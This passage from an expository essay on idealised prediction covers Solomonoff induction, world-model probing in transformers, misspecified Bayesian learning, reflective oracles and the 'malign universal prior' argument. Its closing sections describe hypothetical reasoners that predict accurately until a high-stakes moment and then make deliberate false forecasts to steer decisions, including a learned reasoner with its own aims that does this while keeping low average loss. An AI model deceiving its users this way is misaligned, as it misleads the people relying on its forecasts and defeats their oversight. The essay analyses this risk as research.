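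The theorem gives less support than its title suggests for the claim that a learner that only predicts text must have a world model. It would apply to an ideal learner that could also achieve long sequences of goals outside the text, but perfectly predicting a fixed collection of texts doesn't guarantee that ability. If the text is itself the environment, the learner does have a model of how text continues, but this is true by definition.

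A competent agent's world model can leave out causal relationships. Richens and colleagues give the example of an environment with two variables that change together. An agent can achieve every goal there without representing which variable influences the other, because the transition probabilities are consistent with either direction. It would need to know the direction to adapt if someone altered one of the variables.

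### Board positions in Othello

The best-known search for a world model inside a trained network used the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or the board. They then trained probes, which are small networks that extract a particular fact from another network's internal numbers. The probes could recover which squares were occupied and by which colour. When the researchers changed the internal numbers to represent a different board, the transformer's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

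In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler, linear probe was enough if it classified pieces as "my piece" or "the opponent's piece" instead of black or white. A network can therefore represent the state of the world in terms other than the ones researchers first look for.

Theory predicts the Othello result. Shai and colleagues explain that in a game where the players see everything, the board position determines the probabilities of all future moves, so the belief states correspond to board positions. Othello is a favourable case for the claim about text, because the list of moves completely determines the board position, whereas a newspaper archive doesn't completely determine the events behind it.

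Richens and colleagues add two cautions about such experiments. First, a network can represent the current state without modeling how actions change it. Second, because researchers train the probe on correct answers, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. Experiments that alter the network's internal numbers reduce this second worry, since the changes affect the network's own predictions.

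### Taxi routes and orbits

A learner can also predict well with a poor model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns. The researchers then tested them using an idea similar to causal states. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a model with an accurate map should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different junctions, it should distinguish them.

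The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the models' outputs, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. The models also became much less reliable when forced to take detours.

An ideal learner with enough data would avoid some of these mistakes. If both routes to a junction occur in the data with positive probability, a perfect predictor must give the right continuations after each. The networks failed on such routes, so they were not perfect predictors, even though they looked almost perfect when judged one turn at a time. But if the training journeys always follow the shortest route, a detour has zero probability under the source, and perfect prediction doesn't determine what should follow it. A learner whose shortest explanation was "a street map and a driver who takes the shortest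 route" might still handle detours well, but it would be relying on its prior.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked the same question about physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, but these forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the outputs and found a nonsensical one, which changed with the sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb for particular orbits instead of one law that it could apply to a new task.

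This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't lead a real network to Newton's law. An ideal learner might not do better if it saw only orbits. When planets hardly affect one another, Johannes Kepler's rules predict the same paths as Newton's law. They describe the shape of each orbit, how a planet's speed varies along it, and how the time to complete an orbit depends on the orbit's size, without referring to force. A planet much lighter than its star also follows the same path whatever the planet's mass, so a learner could work out the planet's acceleration from its path, but not the force on it.

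More varied data would give an ideal learner a reason to prefer Newton's law. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a falling apple is, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 1/3,600 of the apple's. Separate rules for apples and moons would have to specify both accelerations, whereas with Newton's law the learner can calculate one from the other. If the learner knows each to within about 1%, not having to specify the second saves about seven bits. Each further moon, comet or tide that the same law explains would save more, until the total saving exceeded the extra bits needed to describe the law.

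## What fails when the ideal learner's assumptions are false

An ideal learner can come to prefer Newton's law only if that law, or something equivalent to it, is among its hypotheses. The convergence theorem for the universal mixture M assumes realisability, which means that the true source is one of the learner's hypotheses. It also assumes that the learner is outside the world it models. People who trust the theorem usually assume as well that hypotheses are passive, so that nothing inside them tries to influence whoever uses them.

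### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses matches the source. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that models almost never match exactly in practice, and that more data generally don't help. A learner whose hypotheses are all false usually settles on the one with the lowest expected log loss, even if it is a poor one.

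The learner can also become extremely confident without good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a learner whose only two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the coin is fair, there is about a one in three chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 100 after 10,000 tosses. The learner would then favour one hypothesis by at least 2^200 to 1, although both are equally wrong.

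A single error of a kind the learner didn't foresee can also badly distort its estimate, because log loss heavily penalises a hypothesis for an outcome to which it assigns almost no probability. Suppose a learner assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve, and a clerk measures the same length 20 times, recording 10 nineteen times and 100 once. The learner's best estimate is the average, 14.5, which is far from both recorded values. Jewson describes two kinds of remedy. The learner can use a distribution that makes large errors less improbable, or replace log loss with a score that limits the penalty for outliers.

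### Noise that varies from point to point

Grünwald and van Ommen found that perfectly accurate data can also mislead a learner. Their learner had to predict a number y from up to 50 inputs. The true relation was

y = 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + random error,

so the other 46 inputs were irrelevant. The learner's hypotheses included this formula, but they all assumed that errors had the same typical size everywhere. In the data they did not. The researchers tossed a fair coin for each data point. If it landed heads, all the inputs and y were exactly zero. If it landed tails, the inputs were random and y included an error.

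The learner moved its weight to complicated formulas with many irrelevant inputs, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the correct formula and would seem harmless. Until it had seen about 100 points, its squared error was roughly three times that of the correct formula, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50, which suggests that a learner with infinitely many would never recover. The experiment can't prove that, though Grünwald and Langford had proved in 2007 that Bayesian learning can fail forever in a more artificial problem. When the errors had the same typical size everywhere, the irrelevant inputs caused no trouble.

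The learner's log loss was good throughout. The complicated formulas nearly agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average is a narrow forecast at zero and a wide one everywhere else. This average matches the varying errors better than any single hypothesis could. The regret theorem still holds, but a low log loss doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the right formula.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner update more slowly, using a learning rate η:

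new weight ∝ old weight × (probability of the data)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In the earlier example, the observation 3 ∘ 1 = 4 raised the odds on addition from even to 81 to 1. With η = ½ it would raise them to only 9 to 1.

The SafeBayes method chooses the learning rate from the data. For each candidate rate, it goes through the data in order and adds up the average loss of the individual hypotheses instead of the loss of their combined forecast. This penalises a mixture that predicts well only because its members disagree. In one example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and needed about twice as many data points as when the model was correct, which is reasonable because half of the points carried almost no information. Ordinary Bayesian methods of choosing the rate didn't work because they again rewarded a low log loss for the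 combined forecast.

The researchers admit that they chose their data to cause trouble, and they leave open whether real data often have the same effect. M would avoid this particular failure because its list includes sources whose errors vary in size, as well as the average of any two computable hypotheses. The failure can't occur in a class that contains all such averages, as Grünwald and van Ommen explain, but most practical models are much narrower.

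### A world that no program can simulate

M's list of hypotheses is incomplete too. Suppose an orb displays, one after another, the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. No program can produce these digits, so M's list doesn't include the true source.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that we should treat its hypotheses as prediction methods instead of possible worlds. By the regret theorem, M predicts every sequence about as well as any computable method does, whatever produced the sequence. M couldn't predict the orb's digits, but neither could a person whose reasoning a computer could imitate.

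The same defence applies when a program can only approximate the laws of nature. If the more accurate of two approximations takes 100 extra bits to describe but saves 0.07 bits per measurement, M will give it more weight than the other after about 1,400 measurements, even though both are false.

M's hypotheses include a program that can use the orb's digits without explaining them. These are the digits of Chaitin's constant, which determine which programs will stop. The program treats each digit as a coin toss when it appears, and later uses the digits to predict which computers in the neighbourhood will finish their calculations. Critics object that M couldn't learn to use the orb, because no program can explain why it keeps giving correct answers. They think M would have to treat its success as a coincidence, but M can use this program to make predictions without such an explanation.

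A simpler case shows a gap in the defence. Suppose a second orb repeats each digit of the first. One short program guesses the first orb's digits and copies them to predict the second's, so it loses one bit per pair of digits, and M's total loss can't be much higher. But the theorem limits only the total, so on some sequences M could do unusually well on the first orb and keep making errors on the second. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary version of M can fail to learn a simple regularity in part of a sequence. They also proved that a normalised version, whose probabilities add up to exactly one, learns every computable regularity of this kind.

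The defence also doesn't cover rivals that no program can imitate. If physics were uncomputable, human brains might make use of that, and M might not predict as well as they do. M would also never give any weight to the hypothesis that the orb displays an uncomputable number, though people can state and consider it. M could therefore predict as well as any program even if none of its hypotheses described the world correctly.

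### A learner inside the world it predicts

A world that contained M would be uncomputable, even without a mysterious orb. Suppose a program could simulate a world in which some machine runs M exactly. We could then calculate M's forecasts by running the simulation and reading the machine's output. But no program can calculate those forecasts, so no program can simulate that world, and the world isn't on M's list.

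*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the consequences for AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses its actions using a mixture much like M. If two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment. Neither then has the true environment among its hypotheses, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Computable learners can have a similar problem. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running their program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither calculation ever finishes.

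In 1993, the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some positive probability to what the others will actually do. This condition, which they called a grain of truth, is hard to guarantee because a player's best strategy, given beliefs about a class of strategies, must itself belong to that class.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give an example of a small class of strategies that contains its own best replies. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. Whatever odds a player gives to the opponent using each of these strategies, one of them is the best reply. But this class covers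 a single known game and leaves out almost everything a real opponent might do.

### How reflective oracles restore realisability

Wyeth and colleagues solve the general problem with a reflective oracle, an idea that Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. The oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult about any program that tosses coins, including itself. In the simplest version, a program can only ask whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p, no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

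The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules permit a random answer in that case. A reflective oracle can therefore assign consistent probabilities even to the kind of sequence that Putnam used against computable predictors.

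The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 40%, outputs 0 with probability 30%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats it as a program that always finishes and outputs 1 with some fixed probability between 40% and 70%. A learner can find this probability by asking whether it is above one half, then whether it is above a quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and continuing to halve the range. After ten questions, the learner knows the probability to within a thousandth.

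A program with access to the oracle can calculate a weighted average of all the programs with access to it. This mixture is therefore one of the learner's own hypotheses, so the learner can consider worlds that contain it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the resulting class includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with suitable priors approach a Nash equilibrium, so that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. If the players don't know the game, a similar result holds for those who repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and act for a while as if it were true.

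*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* applies the idea to prediction alone, and its approach also closes the gap in the two-orb case. It considers models that predict only some of the symbols, such as "the second orb copies the first". The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that follows the partial model where it applies and uses the mixture's forecasts everywhere else. The two have the same loss on the first orb's digits, so all of the mixture's regret comes from the second orb. If the comparison hypothesis has a starting weight of 2^(−100), the mixture loses at most 100 bits on the second orb, however many digits it displays. This proof doesn't work for ordinary M, because M's hypotheses can't access its forecasts.

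No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approach the answers of one such oracle in the limit, just as it can approach M's forecasts. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree. If a program does whatever the oracle predicts, yes and no are both correct answers, so the theorems require all the players to use the same oracle. Public forecasts have the same ambiguity. If people believe a forecast of a petrol shortage, they may cause one by filling their tanks, but a forecast of normal supplies might also have come true.

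Reflective oracles also don't make the learner a physical part of its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI treats its way of choosing actions as fixed, as if nothing in the environment could overwrite it. The players in Wyeth and colleagues' theorems likewise keep their strategies whatever happens in the game. But a real machine can break, or someone can change its software. The 2025 paper also studies joint AIXI, a variant that treats actions and observations as a single sequence to predict, and finds both advantages and failures.

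### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

Because M's list contains every computable hypothesis, some of its hypotheses simulate whole worlds, and those worlds may have inhabitants. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that this makes the universal prior "malign", because the inhabitants could use their influence on M's forecasts for their own ends. Christiano later called the original post unclear and retold the argument as a story in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Mark Xu set it out in detail in 2020 in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It has five premises:

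1. M weighs programs by their length and ignores their running time, so a program that simulates an entire universe can have a large weight.
2. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
3. Some of these beings could work out which part of their universe the program uses as its output, and take control of that part.
4. Some of them would want to, because they care about universes where people use M to make important decisions. They would predict correctly for as long as necessary, and then make predictions that lead to the decisions they want.
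5. Programs that contain such beings are about as short as the honest explanation of the same data.

If all five are true, M's forecast at an important moment depends partly on beings who are trying to manipulate whoever relies on it.

Xu uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate how short such a program could be. The rules, a starting pattern and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals might take 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes with intelligent life. Much of this is guesswork. Xu assumes the starting pattern fits in a square of eight by eight cells, but nobody knows whether a pattern that small could lead to intelligent life.

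Whether these programs can match the weight of the honest explanation is even harder to estimate. The honest explanation has to describe the laws of our universe and specify which planet, machine and sensor the data come from. If this takes 1,000 bits and describing the beings' universe takes 130, the beings could match the honest explanation by devoting a fraction 2^(−870) of their influence to this learner. Xu expects them to concentrate on important decisions, and on versions of M whose universal computer gives their own universe a short description. By Xu's rough figures, this would multiply their weight by between a billion and a trillion, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Since nobody can estimate the other quantities to within 40 bits, the comparison could go either way.

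M normally gives less weight to a program that predicts correctly for a time and then changes, such as the hypothesis that the clerk stops carrying after line 1,000. Xu replies that this penalty doesn't apply here, because the beings decide for themselves when to deceive, so the change needs no extra code. Beings with opposing aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu answers that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest of these universes might have most of the influence.

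M's loss bound limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. Suppose such programs have 99% of the weight and assign probability 1 to the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, while the honest programs assign probability 1 to the right one. M loses 6.6 bits, and the deceptive programs lose all their weight. A bound of 1,000 bits would still allow about 150 errors of this size. A single error might do serious harm, because the beings would choose to cause it when it mattered most.

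### Whether the beings could understand M

The argument faces a difficulty because M is uncomputable. The beings live in universes that a program can simulate, so they can't calculate M's forecasts or simulate a world in which someone uses M. They could therefore influence M, but without foreseeing what its users would do. At best, they could simulate people who use a computable substitute and foresee how those people would use it. But they would have hardly any influence on a substitute designed for practical use, because its designers would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe before making a prediction is extremely slow.

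A further problem is that the beings would have to simulate their own universe to simulate someone who uses a method like M, because that person runs a great many programs, including the one that contains the beings. The simulation would run more slowly than the original. By the time it reached the moment when the person read the beings' output, that moment would be long past in their own universe.

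Defenders of the argument reply that manipulation requires only a rough understanding of the target. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess what makes officials trust an adviser without simulating the government or the other nine experts. Defenders add that the argument doesn't depend on M being uncomputable. A large enough computer could exactly calculate the forecasts of a mixture of all programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. With a generous enough time limit, the mixture would still include universes with intelligent beings.

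This reply removes the contradiction but doesn't show that the beings would succeed. Any beings in the mixture would still need to learn enough about its users to know which false prediction would help the beings, and nobody has produced a formal model in which they can learn this.

### The same argument without a universal prior

Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* that the argument doesn't depend on M. In Matolcsi's example, people must decide whether to go to war with an alien civilisation or accept its demands. They ask an honest and very capable AI system which choice their president would approve of ten years later. By any normal calculation, the answer is war. But the system infers that it is more likely to be in a simulation than in the real world, because simulating such decisive moments would take few resources. The simulators might share the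 aliens' values and be trying to influence real systems of the same kind. If so, the simulated president will approve only of accepting the demands, so the system predicts that choice.

This version avoids the uncomputability problem, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and the system only has to make reasonable guesses about them. Matolcsi also points out that people were wrong to ask the system only for a probability, because a good decision also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 such systems are in small simulations, and the real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The real case then matters about a million times more than all the simulated ones together, so people should act as though the decision were real, even though the system's forecast stays the same.

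The forecast isn't obviously wrong. If a good prior implies that we are probably in a simulation, perhaps we should accept that conclusion instead of calling it an attack. One critic of Christiano's argument took this view but later partly changed position because of embeddedness, the fact that anyone who reasons about our world is part of it. M doesn't assume that its data come from a machine that makes predictions. The data could also come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a robot's sensors. A hypothesis about beings who target decision-makers already implies most of this information, so it needs fewer extra bits. Since we already know that reasoners are part of the world, the honest hypothesis's disadvantage looks like a flaw in M's prior, which the beings could exploit.

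The critic still doubts that the universal prior is malign in practice. The beings would need a reason to care about other universes and enough computing power to simulate them. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypotheses that predicted interference then.

### Learners that are only approximately ideal

For a learner that someone could build, the most serious of these problems is a list of hypotheses that leaves out the true one. By Putnam's argument, every computable learner fails on some computable source, and Jewson notes that even very complex models may be misspecified. A broader list makes this less likely but takes more compute. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment shows that a good log loss doesn't prove that the model is good, so someone who wanted the right formula would have to test for it separately. Their examples were small regression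 problems and don't show how often large neural networks fail in the same way.

Uncomputable physics would make little difference to such a learner, because it could use only computable methods. Embeddedness matters more. A computable learner can exist in a computable world, but it can't simulate in full detail a world with other machines as powerful as itself, so it has to rely on simplified models of them. This often works well. Some game-playing programs, for example, choose good moves by simulating random play by both sides after the first few turns. It works less well when the other machines adapt to the learner's forecasts, because the models may leave out that adaptation.

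The original malign-prior argument applies only to a learner that can run programs long enough for civilisations to evolve inside them. Even a mild preference for speed would weaken it. If the learner penalised a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time, a program that took 2^200 steps to simulate a universe would be penalised 160 bits more than an equally short program that took 2^40 steps. A faithful simulation of our own universe would also be penalised, so the learner would have to use shortcuts instead.

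One of those shortcuts could be a general-purpose reasoner, since a single compact reasoner can predict many different things. If it had aims of its own, it could make a few deliberate errors at important moments and still have a low average loss. This could happen without any simulated universes, so it is the part of the argument most relevant to real machines. Whether a particular training method would produce such a reasoner is an empirical question, which we can't settle using the theory of M.
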